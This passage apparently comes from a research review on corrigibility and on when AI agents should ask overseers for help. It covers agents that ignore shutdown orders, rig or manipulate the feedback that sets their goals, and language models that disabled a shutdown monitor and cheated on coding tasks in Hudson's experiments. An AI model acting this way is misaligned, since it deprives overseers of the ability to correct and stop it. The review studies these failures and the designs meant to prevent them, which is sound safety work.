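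Milli and colleagues used this last property to build a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in their simulations). For each order, it works out which weights it would have inferred from that order alone, and whether it would then have obeyed. A robot with a correct model would nearly always have obeyed. If the robot finds too many orders that it would have disobeyed, it keeps obeying permanently. Suppose three options score −1, 0 and +1 on everything the robot can measure. No weights make the middle option best, so an order to take it suggests that the human cares about something the robot can't measure. In the simulations, robots with missing features did better with the test than without it, and robots with complete models did no worse.

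The test cannot detect every omission. In the case with two options, each option is the best under some weight on the first feature, so the robot passes the test and then overrules the human. Carey describes a deeper failure. Suppose the human always picks a good action, and the robot's model does not distinguish it from a bad one. The robot treats the two as one action and predicts the human's choice perfectly. After the initial period, it chooses that action itself and carries out the bad version every time. If the good action was to shut down, the robot passes the test and then ignores shutdown orders forever.

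### Learning the rule as well as the values

Rohin Shah does not find fully updated deference very compelling either. In the discussion under michaelcohen's post, he gave two other reasons to doubt that uncertainty about values would make a superintelligent agent safe. Designers may be unable to write a prior that is sure to give the truth a reasonable probability, which he took to be Carey's point. They may also be unable to choose the right likelihood, the rule that connects what people do with what they value, which is not a fact about the world that the agent can look up. An agent with neither fault would be the one he called aligned but not corrigible. On the second point, michaelcohen agreed that the likelihood is an arbitrary choice but was not convinced that a good one is prohibitively hard to find, even though the agent would also have to be unable to manipulate it.

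An agent that is also unsure of the rule can't learn it from the same answers alone. The overseer who says "yes" 60% of the time may want the action and answer correctly 60% of the time, or may not want it and say "yes" 60% of the time to end the conversation. Both explanations predict the same answers. If these are the agent's only two hypotheses and it gives the first a probability of 0.7, it will still give it 0.7 after a million questions. It therefore has no reason to ask even one, and acts alone on its prior. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the general point that nobody can infer both a person's rewards and their rationality from behaviour without normative assumptions. Designers therefore have to supply some of the rule themselves, and they can't use the agent's questions to check whether they supplied the right one.

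Contradicting the agent may not correct it either. In a comment on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Gleave imagines an agent that is convinced its overseer loves vanilla ice cream. When the overseer begs for chocolate, the agent may decide that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes and serve vanilla. An agent that was still unsure might have listened. Gleave would still rather have an assistant that asks only when it is unsure, provided that its uncertainty is well calibrated. Carey's faulty robot is an example of what happens when it is not.

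Carey proposes a small, separate module that would detect shutdown commands and override the agent, so that the last line of defence would not rely on the agent's beliefs. Programmers could check the module's code rigorously, which they could not do for a whole prior over human values. The agent would also need to have no incentive to damage the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the agent's prior, reward function or list of actions were wrong. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system but does not construct one.

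Several later designs also avoid making the agent's deference depend on its uncertainty. The fixed utilities in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* penalize first moves that permanently remove future options. *Corrigibility Transformation* modifies the agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. Overman and Bayati, whose model has no hidden values, address only when to use a limited supply of oversight. *The Veto Variable* describes Thornley's proposal for an agent with incomplete preferences. This agent is neutral between futures of different lengths, so it has no preference about when somebody shuts it down.

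These designs are meant to keep the agent from resisting correction, but none of them corrects a wrong posterior. Somebody still has to notice the error, and an overseer who says "yes" to get rid of a question may not be watching closely enough to notice it.

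## Setting the incentive to ask

An overseer who says "yes" to get rid of a question may be getting too many questions. The agent's designers can change how many the agent asks by changing how many points each question deducts from its reward. Until now the deduction has been 0.05 points a question, to represent the overseer's time, but the designers could deduct more, deduct nothing, or add points for asking.

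### Too high, too low and below zero

In a single round of the running example, an agent with a truthful overseer asks when its probability that the overseer wants the action is between $c$ and $1 - c/2$. Suppose every round brings a new request, and the agent's probabilities are accurate and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent then asks in a fraction $1 - 3c/2$ of rounds, takes an unwanted action in $c^2/8$ of them, and fails to take a wanted one in $c^2/2$.

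| Price | Questions per 1,000 rounds | Unwanted actions | Missed wanted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 985 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 925 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.20 | 700 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 250 | 31 | 125 |
| 0.67 or more | 0 | 56 | 222 |

Mistakes grow with the square of the penalty for asking, so setting it slightly too high does little harm. Lowering the penalty from 0.05 to 0.01 adds 60 questions and prevents fewer than two mistakes. If the penalty is two thirds or more, the agent never asks, whatever it believes.

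A high price does more damage when the overseer's wish stays the same, because an early mistake then lasts. With 1,000 rounds ahead and answers that are right four times in five, the agent stopped asking once "yes" answers led by seven. At a price of 5 points, it would stop at a lead of about four and be 64 times as likely to be wrong. If it were wrong, it would repeat the mistake in nearly every remaining round.

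If answering questions tires the overseer, a low price for asking can make the answers less accurate. Suppose the agent handles 500 requests a day, each with a probability of 0.7 that the overseer wants the action, and every question lowers the accuracy of all that day's answers by 0.1 percentage points. If the price is 0.05, the value of the overseer's time, an agent that judges each question on its own keeps asking until an answer is worth only 0.05. This happens at about 423 questions, when the overseer is wrong 42% of the time and the day's questions have gained nothing after their price. With half as many questions, the overseer would be wrong 21% of the time and the questions would gain about 58 points after their price. To make the agent stop there, the designers would have to charge about 0.33 per question, more than six times the value of the overseer's time, and they would have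 to know how quickly this overseer tires.

If the designers reward the agent for asking instead, it asks in every round, even when it already knows the answer. They could limit the reward to questions the agent is unsure about, but the agent would then gain by staying unsure, for instance by asking vague questions.

### Budgets and stakes

A fixed budget of questions limits the overseer's work directly. If the agent may ask 250 questions in 1,000 rounds and knows what requests to expect, it should ask only when an answer is worth more than 0.5. It would ask the same questions if each one had a price of 0.5.

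The two designs behave differently when the forecast is wrong. If twice as many doubtful requests arrive, an agent that pays a price per question asks twice as many questions, and the overseer has to handle the extra load. An agent with a budget of questions can ask about only half of the requests, and once the budget runs out it acts alone, however doubtful the case is. If it instead has questions left near the end of the period, it has nothing better to use them on than trivial doubts.

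A fixed penalty of 0.05 points for asking already makes the agent ask more when more is at stake, if it knows the stakes. When an unwanted action loses 200 points instead of 2, the agent should act alone only if its chance of being wrong is below 0.05/200, or one in 4,000. But an agent that mistakes the 200-point loss for a 2-point loss will act alone with up to a 2.5% chance of being wrong, accepting an expected loss of up to 5 points to avoid the 0.05-point penalty.

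The designers can correct this by charging less for risky requests. At a price of 0.0005, the agent that misjudges the stakes by a factor of 100 acts alone only when the chance that the deletion is unwanted is below one in 4,000, just as it would if it knew the stakes. But somebody other than the agent has to decide which requests are risky, or the same misjudgement will recur. A list of risky requests, such as deletions and payments, protects only against dangers that its authors foresaw. And if the agent is certain that the overseer wants the deletion, it won't ask at any positive price.

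### Checks the agent cannot foresee

Random checks reach even an agent that is certain and wrong, because they do not depend on its decision to ask. In *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Paul Christiano describes a system that consults a person only with a small probability, say 0.001%, each time it needs human feedback. The person may answer long after the decision. Whether or not it consults the person, the system predicts what they would say if consulted and acts on that prediction. Christiano's grant summary, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, presents this as a middle course between humans controlling every decision and controlling none.

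At that rate a person answers about ten questions in a million decisions. The agent in the running example needed about 12 answers to settle a single wish, so it would have to learn mostly from other evidence. Christiano expects a sophisticated system to manage this. Anyone who has heard a person say "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the person will object to a plan that drops them. Weaker systems need more direct answers, but many similar machines can share them, and one person might oversee thousands of machines in a warehouse by reviewing a few decisions a day. The rate cannot fall to zero, because the system needs some data and the person needs some practice.

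His companion piece, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the timing of the draw matters. After the system has decided the cases, the designers pick some at random to check. If the system cannot predict the draw, the checked cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so a system that behaves well on them must behave well on the others. A system that could predict the draw might behave well only on the cases it expected to be checked.

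Random checks find common mistakes quickly but rare ones hardly at all. If 300 checks turn up no mistake, the designers can be about 95% confident that the system errs in fewer than 1% of rounds. Those checks would almost certainly miss a mistake that happens once in 100,000 rounds. For the agent that took the wrong action for 950,000 rounds after the overseer's wishes changed, checking 0.1% of rounds would reveal the problem after about 1,000 rounds on average, and checking 0.001% would reveal it after about 100,000. Neither rate would save an archive unless the system correctly predicted the objection before deleting it.

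Designers can also use the checks to test the price. At a price of 0.05, an agent with accurate probabilities is wrong at most 2.5% of the time when it acts without asking. If the overseer objects to 10% of those actions, the agent is overconfident. But the agent can't use the checks to report a danger it has noticed, such as the collapsed bracket in the warehouse, so it still needs to be able to ask.

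Very rare checks can change how the overseer answers them. *Humans get different counterfactuals* warns that plans built on tiny probabilities depend on how people behave when the unlikely event happens. In one case it favors a chance of one in a hundred, high enough that people would prepare for the event and wouldn't conclude from it that their whole picture of the world is wrong. An overseer who hears from a machine once in ten years might well suspect a fault and refuse everything, and the system would then predict a refusal for every decision.

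Christiano does not claim that random checks make a system cooperate. The system could still try to bypass the person, and the predictor is another part that can fail.

### When the agent can steer the answer

Suppose an assistant can word its question so that the overseer says "yes" whenever they want the action, and also five times in six when they don't. Before subtracting the price of asking, an assistant that treats any "yes" as proof that the overseer wants the action expects 0.95 points from this wording and only 0.7 from a neutral one. It will therefore choose the slanted question, which is really worth 0.2. An assistant that accounts for the effect of its wording can calculate the 0.2 in advance and will ask neutrally.

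In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) named this problem, in which an agent still acquiring its values manipulates the process that selects them. He found that it can be fully solved for agents that hold probabilities over utility functions, but at the time nobody knew how to build general agents of that kind.

Five years later, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned the idea into two definitions. A learning process takes a complete history $h$ of actions and observations and gives a probability $P(R \mid h)$ to each reward function $R$. Write $\bar R(h)$ for the average reward function under those probabilities. The process is riggable if the agent can change the average it expects to end up with by changing its policy $\pi$. It is unriggable if, from every point onwards,

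$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\bar R(h)$$

is the same for every policy. The process is uninfluenceable if it only ever learns facts about the environment $\mu$ that the agent did not bring about. There must then be fixed probabilities $P(R \mid \mu)$ such that

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

In their example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and takes the answer as final. Banking would bring the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

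| What the child believes about the answers | Uninfluenceable | Unriggable |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | Yes | Yes |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | No | Yes |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | No | No |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If the child knows that they disagree, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. In the middle case, the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the right career depends on which parent the child asks, so it cannot be a fact about that world.

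Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds only in a weaker sense. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same averages, given a large enough set of environments. The replacement can be very odd. For example, in the middle case, when both parents would say "banker", it rewards the child with one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medical reward.

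Unriggable processes still allow some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to losing, whichever colour it gets. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half whether or not it makes this change, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

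### Asking too much, too little or the wrong person

Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated robots on the career problem. The robot asks a parent by walking to them on a small grid, and loses 0.1 points with each step. Even when it knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it walks to the mother before collecting the money, because only an actual answer makes banking its goal. It scores 9.5 this way, instead of the 9.9 it could have scored by going straight to the money.

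When both parents would say "doctor", the robot avoids them. Until it asks, it counts the two careers equally, so it goes straight for the money and credits itself with 4.9 points, although its true reward is −0.1. Asking and then fetching the stethoscope would give it 0.7. Removing the penalty for walking to the parents would not fix this, since the robot loses much more by hearing the answer than by walking to get it. The designers would have to give it more than 4.2 extra points for asking, and the same reward would encourage it to ask in the other case, where asking is pointless.

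If all four combinations are equally likely, the robot asks the father because he is nearer, and it expects 5.2 points. But if the designers meant the mother's answer to count, it actually averages 2.45, compared with 5.0 for a robot that walks the extra steps to her. When an agent can choose among several overseers, a penalty for asking therefore affects whom it asks as well as how often.

An agent may not ask even if every reward function scores asking above acting. In an example from an online forum, an agent with such reward functions is deciding whether to give a person heroin. If it gives the heroin, it will see the person's ecstasy and conclude that giving heroin is worth 5 and asking first is worth 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will conclude that giving heroin is worth −1 and asking is worth 1. Asking is better by both conclusions, but the agent gives the heroin because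 it expects 5 from doing so and only 1 from asking. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function it might learn. If the process is riggable, some relabelling of the reward functions always leads to such a choice.

An agent may also ask only after it has acted. *Reward function learning the value function* describes a household robot whose task, cooking or washing, depends on which of two levers it touched last. Its best plan, which scores 0.8, is to cook two pizzas and then walk to the lever that makes cooking its task. Stopping after the pizzas would have scored 0.95 on the cooking task, so the walk only justifies what the robot has already done. An office assistant could similarly act first and then ask the colleague most likely to approve. The post compares asking the programmer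 with looking up the right goal on a list that the agent can also edit.

### Limiting what the agent can say

One defence is to restrict the wording of the agent's messages. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a program that earns a reward for admitting forum users who know a password. If the program can send only a fixed message asking for the password, it cannot affect who knows the password. If it can send any message, it earns the most by telling everyone the password and letting them in. But fixed wording can also prevent an agent from telling the human something they need to know. In the file-deletion game, the assistant could safely defer every time only because it could tell the human which version of the code it had.

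Another proposal, from a reader's comment on *Reward function learning*, is to have the agent choose questions purely for their value of information. The post's author objected that such an agent might look for a series of questions that leads people to say they want to be lobotomised and kept in drugged bliss. The reader replied that an answer the agent can predict has no value as information. If the agent updates its beliefs correctly, no series of questions can be expected to move them in a chosen direction. The reader conceded that the approach fails if the agent is already confident of something wildly wrong.

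This reply works if the overseer's preferences exist before the question. The author's deeper objection was that asking informs the agent, helps people discover what they want, and also leads them to form new preferences. The last effect is necessary because people's wishes are so incomplete, but nobody has a clear rule for distinguishing helping someone make up their mind from manipulating them.

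*Heroin model* describes an agent that manipulates a person's preferences in practice even though it regards them as an unchangeable historical fact. The agent can either force heroin on the person or not, and then observes how strongly they seek the drug. If such an agent mistakes a craving for evidence of a lifelong wish, it can gain by causing the craving. As with a misspecified model, the fault is in the agent's rule for interpreting behaviour.

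Armstrong and colleagues' more general remedy is to tie the agent's goal to an answer it cannot affect. If the agent is told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope in an hour, it can rig the result by writing the note itself. Telling it to maximise the reward that somebody would have written if nobody had switched it on prevents this. The agent may still ask questions, but only to find out what that person would have written. It doesn't ask when it already knows, as the robot did about the mother's answer.

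The designers must then specify the imaginary case exactly, including what counts as asking and who counts as the overseer. They also give up flexibility, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process to be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An uninfluenceable process can also be a bad one. *Reward function learning* points out that "learn what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable, and so is taking instructions from an infant who answers at random.

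### Compensating the agent for the answer

Indifference methods leave the agent able to influence the answer but remove its reason to do so. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe three aims for such methods. The first is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. The second is to make the agent behave as if some event could never happen. The third is to have the agent change from one reward function to another as if it had not expected the change.

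The usual tool is a compensating payment. In the running example, the agent expects 0.1 points before it asks, 1 point after a "yes" and nothing after a "no". The designers can deduct 0.9 points after a "yes" and add 0.1 after a "no". The agent then expects 0.1 points whatever the overseer says, so it has no incentive to slant the question. But it also has no incentive to ask a neutral question, and it won't give up even 0.05 points to ask one.

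The designers could raise both outcomes to 0.7 by deducting 0.3 after a "yes" and adding 0.7 after a "no". The agent would now give up some reward to ask, and would still not prefer either answer. However, the compensation would have become a reward for asking, because the agent would receive 0.7 for any question, even one whose answer reveals nothing about the overseer's wishes.

An indifferent agent has no reason to protect its line of communication with the overseer. Like the agent described by Soares and colleagues, it also has no reason to build machines that obey shutdown commands. Carey suggests fixing the matched reward, which failed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by basing it on the reward the system would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

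### Giving the agent a refusal it does not use

*Corrigibility Transformation*, which Rubi Hudson posted in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, starts from the opposite end. It gives the agent a free way to refuse any change to its goal, then rewards it for accepting. Every action $a$ comes in two versions, $a_0$, which refuses updates, and $a_1$, which accepts them. If $G$ is the original goal, the new reward for choosing version $i$ in state $s$ is

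$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i = 1].$$

The term $Q_G(s, a_0)$ is the total future reward under $G$ that the agent predicts if it takes the action, refuses updates and keeps pursuing $G$. The second term adds a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting. The agent receives this score as soon as it chooses and gives no weight to later scores.

Suppose a target is worth 32 points, less 5% for each step. The direct route takes ten steps and has a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90% of the time. The detour takes fourteen steps and passes a button that blocks such requests. With a bonus of 8, the scores are as follows.

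| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse shutdown | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept shutdown | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, refuse shutdown | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept shutdown | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The agent can refuse a request without penalty, so it gains nothing by walking to the button. It also loses nothing by accepting, because its score is then computed as if it had refused. It receives the bonus whether or not anybody requests a shutdown, so it has no reason to provoke a request. Hudson proved that the transformed agent pursues the original goal as well as an untransformed one until the first request arrives, and that it lets people interrupt an action halfway through.

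The proof assumes that the original goal assigns no intrinsic value to its own survival, and that an action has the same effects whatever goal motivates it. Every method of blocking updates must also carry at least a slight penalty, since otherwise the agent has no reason to avoid it. The designers must specify which channels count as legitimate.

Hudson tested the method on two small grids. In the first, the agent had to cross one legitimate shutdown tile and one illegitimate one, each with a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agents accepted legitimate shutdowns in 89% or 92% of runs, depending on whether the illegitimate tile was active, which is about as often as a request arrived. None of the other agents accepted them in more than 10% of runs. Agents that could not refuse mostly disabled the legitimate tile before they reached it.

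In the second test, agents collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a request to switch to a policy that took only ripe fruit. Ordinary agents refused about 95% of these requests when fruit was plentiful. Agents that could not refuse avoided correction by staying away from supervision. They picked an average of 0.33 fruits under supervision, compared with 7.8 for ordinary agents. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted nearly every one, but they also passed over ripe fruit next to them to seek updates. The transformed agents accepted about as often without passing over nearby ripe fruit.

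The method also worked on language models when given only as an instruction. Hudson gave three models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time, but this fell to 1% when they were instructed to pursue the transformed goal. The instruction made them easier to stop but didn't make them better behaved, since they still tried to cheat in about 92% of cases.

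The transformation does not determine when the agent should ask. Hudson relies on the original goal to keep people well enough informed to intervene, so the designers still have to set the incentive to ask in that goal. They also have to choose the form of the answer carefully. If the overseer's reply arrives as a change of goal, the agent values the question as if it would refuse the reply. The question is then worth nothing to the agent, so it will not give up 0.05 to ask. If the reply arrives as ordinary evidence, the agent asks whenever doing so serves its original goal, which is never the case if it is already certain and wrong.

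## Experiments with agents that pay for help

The theorems describe agents that can work out what an answer is worth. Most agents researchers have built learn by trial and error instead. Several groups have penalized such agents for asking for help and recorded when the agents stop asking.

### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and colleagues ran some of the earliest of these experiments. In each of 10,000 rounds, their agent chose among options that gave a reward of 1 or 0, and it saw the reward only if it paid 2 points, or 50 points in a second version. Both amounts are more than the agent can earn in a round, so paying to see a reward is worthwhile only if it improves many later choices. In one test with six options, the best gave a reward 70% of the time and the next best 50%. An agent that always chose the second-best option would earn about 2,000 fewer points than one that always chose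 the best. With 2,000 points, an agent could see 1,000 rewards at 2 points each, but only 40 at 50 points each.

Working out exactly what an answer is worth would take about $n^{2K}$ states of belief for $K$ options and $n$ rounds, or $10^{48}$ in this test. Krueger and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb. The agent estimates $\hat m$, the number of answers in a row it would need before the second-best option looked as good as the best. It pays only if

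$$c\,\hat m < \alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}},$$

where $\widehat{\text{Regret}}$ is what it expects to lose by committing to its current favourite now, and $\alpha$ sets how eager it is to ask. If the agent has seen nine rewards from the rival option and the estimated gap is 0.2, their formula gives eight answers. With $\alpha = 1$ and 10,000 rounds left, the agent then pays 2 points if it expects to lose more than 0.0016 points a round by committing. It pays 50 points only if it expects to lose more than 0.04. Once it declines to pay, it learns nothing more and so never pays again.

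The rule never quite beat the alternatives, but it was more robust to changes in the price of asking. One alternative asked with probability $1/t$ in round $t$, which comes to about ten questions in 10,000 rounds. Another stopped asking once the underlying learning algorithm had narrowed its choice to one option. Both ignored the price and sometimes did badly as a result.

Krueger and colleagues also tried tasks with several steps, at prices of 1 and 10 points, over 4,096 episodes. One was a long corridor that forks at the end. Every route goes through the corridor, so its rewards can't affect any choice, and only the two states at the end are worth asking about. Agents that estimated the value of information separately for each state did better because they didn't ask about the corridor's rewards. If knowing a reward is worth 0.01 points an episode, such an agent asks about it 41 times at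 a price of 1 and four times at a price of 10.

In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, the same agents collected more reward but asked so often that they did worse overall. At the higher price, an agent that never asked did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior, and they warned against treating the results as a rigorous evaluation. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) later related the problem to Bayes-adaptive decision processes, in which the agent's beliefs are part of the state it plans over.

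### Agents that never start paying

Some standard learning methods fail earlier, because they give the agent no reason to ask even once. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) illustrates this with a corridor that has a small coin at the end near the agent and a large coin at the far end. The agent receives the value of any coin it collects, but it sees that value only if it first presses a button, and pressing the button reduces its reward.

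Many learning algorithms are optimistic: they assume an untried action is excellent until evidence shows otherwise. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally good, so it takes the nearer one without pressing the button. Because it doesn't observe the reward, its estimate doesn't change and it takes the same coin next time. Posterior sampling can fail in the same way, because any hypothesis the agent draws already specifies every reward, so paying to see a reward looks wasteful.

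Parisi and colleagues tested this in monitored Markov decision processes, in which a second process, the monitor, controls whether the agent sees its reward. The agents moved around small grids with a large coin worth 1 and small coins worth 0.1. In the simplest version that charged for observations, the agent could ask to see its current reward for 0.2 points. In others, to see the reward, it had to switch on a monitor, pick whichever expert was available, or complete a sequence of steps at 0.2 points each. The best final policy never pays for an observation, but an agent that stops paying too early may never learn that the large coin is better.

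Agents using five common exploration methods learned fairly quickly when rewards were always visible. When rewards were hidden, the agents ended up with worse policies in most of the 100 runs, especially under the harder monitors. They saw too few rewards because they avoided the actions that would have revealed them.

Parisi and colleagues separate exploring from earning reward. Their agent counts how often it has tried each combination of situation and action, including the action of asking. Whenever the smallest count falls too far below the logarithm of the number of steps, the agent tries that combination, even if it expects to lose reward by doing so. With a threshold of 1, it tries each combination about nine times in the first 10,000 steps and 14 times in the first million. This was the only method that found the best policy in the vast majority of runs in every setting. However,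 the agent kept paying for observations after its policy was already optimal, because the counts don't measure what an answer is worth.

The method has trouble when some rewards can never be observed. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a grid with a treasure worth 1, a snake worth −10, and several cells where the agent also loses 10 points but can never observe the loss. The earlier agent kept walking into those cells. The new agent assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, and it sets aside some episodes just to try to observe rewards, so that this pessimism doesn't stop it from looking. It learned to avoid the cells even when the monitor, which takes 0.2 points per step, worked only one time in twenty. At that rate, the agent loses an average of 4 points for each reward it observes, four times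 the value of the treasure.

The new agent did better than the earlier one on 43 of 48 test problems and about as well on the other five. In these tests, the number of episodes set aside for looking grows only with the logarithm of the total, which, using natural logarithms, means about seven in the first thousand episodes and 14 in the first million. The agent becomes autonomous in the long run because its designers chose that schedule, not because it judges that it has learned enough. Kazemipour and colleagues describe deciding when to stop looking as an optimal stopping problem that others could solve better.

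### A robot that waters plants

All these agents kept a separate record for every situation, which works only in tiny worlds. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) used neural networks for a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, a task with more than $10^{18}$ possible situations. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It can ask to see its reward at every step, but loses 0.2 points each time it asks.

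They trained three versions that differed only in how they treated unseen rewards.

| What the robot does with an unseen reward | When it asks after training |
|---|---|
| Fills it in with a prediction learned from the rewards it has seen | It soon stops asking |
| Counts it as zero | At every step |
| Leaves that step out of its learning | Only when it waters a plant |

Only the robot that learned to predict its rewards reached the best policy, which is to water the plants and never ask. The robot that counts unseen rewards as zero records 0.8 points for watering a dry plant if it asks and zero if it doesn't, so it keeps paying to see a reward that it would receive anyway. An overseer might mistake the constant questions caused by this accounting error for caution. The error doesn't explain why the robot also asks on steps where it only moves.

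An agent that predicts rewards can also stop asking questions too soon. Mohammedalamen and Bowling found that the networks sometimes generalized wrongly to situations where the robot never sees a reward. To make the robot more cautious, they trained several reward models and improved its policy against the average of the worst few. As in Cohen and Hutter's work, this pessimism provides some of the protection that asking questions can't.

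### Confident at the wrong moment

The agents described so far paid for information while they were learning. Other experiments let a trained agent hand control to an expert when it meets something new. The best-known test uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin worth 10 points. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training and in a random place during testing. Many of the trained agents ran past the coin to the far wall, because they had learned to go right, which had always led to the coin in training.

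Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let such an agent ask for help. Whenever it asked, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was another program, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The researchers set no price on asking, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. They compared methods that asked in the same share of steps, across 1,000 levels.

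The first five signals for when to ask were based on the probabilities that the agent gave to its possible moves. For example, the agent asked when its most probable move had an unusually low probability, or when the probabilities were spread unusually evenly. With each of the five signals, the agent reached the coin more often than it did when it never asked, and there was no significant difference between the signals. But the agent asked mostly at the far wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level.

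These probabilities measure how sure the agent is of its next move, given what it has learned to do, not whether it has learned the right goal. Going right was correct in every training level, so an agent that sees a coin halfway along still goes right with its usual confidence. It becomes unsure only when it reaches the wall and the level doesn't end. In Bayesian terms, the agent has never represented "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" as different goals, so it can't assign any value to asking which one is right.

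Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, a program that measures how much a scene differs from those in training. This worked somewhat better, especially when they applied the detector to the agent's internal representation of the scene instead of the raw picture. But the agent's requests for help were unrelated to the appearance of a coin in the middle. An agent that asked at random did about as well as the agent with the detector, and significantly better than the agents that relied on their own uncertainty.

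Random requests have the advantage of coming early. An agent that asks in 10% of steps, chosen at random, has a 65% chance of asking at least once in any ten steps, including the ten before it passes the coin. An agent that asks only when it is unsure may have no chance of asking in those steps.

Trinh and colleagues trained controllers on the test levels themselves to find out how much better an agent could do. A designer couldn't do this for an unforeseen situation. A controller that received the raw picture asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. One that received only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% of steps without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both did far better than asking at random, but the second seems to have done so without any information about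 the coin. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin.

This can be a problem for the familiarity check in Plaut and colleagues' algorithms. If the agent compares situations in its own representation, two levels that differ only in the coin's position will look the same to it.

### A benchmark for handing over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. Its benchmark, YRC-Bench, pairs a novice that has mastered its training tasks with an expert at the harder test tasks. A separate policy decides at every step which of them acts, so control can pass to the expert and back.

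The benchmark deducts $\alpha \bar R$ points for each step under the expert's control, where $\bar R$ is the expert's average reward per step and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert usually earns 10 points in 100 steps. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a novice loses 0.05 points for each step of help, so it keeps about 5 points if it hands over the whole task. At $\alpha = 1$, it keeps about 0. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over a range of $\alpha$ values instead of choosing one.

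The expert isn't available in training, so the designers have to choose a rule for asking before the novice has ever had help. Danesh and colleagues choose one by simulating the situation on the training tasks. A weaker copy of the novice, trained on fewer tasks, stands in for the novice, and the real novice stands in for the expert. Methods chosen this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments.

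No method performed best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, at a rate chosen in rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the novice's confidence did significantly better than the anomaly detector in ten environments, so the detector's advantage in the CoinRun study doesn't hold in general.

Most methods also fell well short of a controller trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present. Danesh and colleagues looked for the cause by replacing one part of each method at a time. A perfect rehearsal made little difference in most environments. Allowing richer rules than a threshold on one number made a large difference in ten of the 19. Controllers trained with the raw observation did better in 15 environments than those that had only the novice's internal signals. A novice trained only to act alone apparently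 doesn't learn much about when it needs help.

The experts are programs that don't tire, and the penalty for asking stays the same throughout a task. The novices learn nothing from the help they get. A Bayesian agent asks less as it learns, but the CoinRun agent doesn't change during testing. If its threshold makes it ask in 20% of steps, it asks about as often in the thousandth level as in the first, so it never becomes autonomous.

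### Other reasons to ask

Researchers have tried triggers other than low confidence. *Active Reward Learning for Co-Robotic Vision Based Exploration in Bandwidth Limited Environments* (Jamieson, How and Girdhar, 2020) describes a robot that comes close to calculating the value of information. The robot explores a remote place, such as the sea floor, and can send its operator only a few images to ask whether they are interesting. For each image, it calculates whether either answer would change its route, and how much more reward it would then expect. It sends the image with the highest expected gain.

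In simulations with some kinds of slow connection, this robot collected up to 17% more reward per mission than with the next-best criterion for choosing which image to send. The other criteria included sending the image it was least sure about and sending the one it would learn most from. The result fits value-of-information theory. But Jamieson and colleagues treated the cost of each question as negligible, so their experiment covers which questions to ask but doesn't address when to stop asking.

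*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a price for asking. Its agent keeps a posterior based on a rater's past comparisons and can pay the same rater for another one. It asks only if its two best options have similar expected rewards. This rule takes little computation, but the agent, like SAGE, may ask even when the choice hardly matters. The results so far are preliminary.

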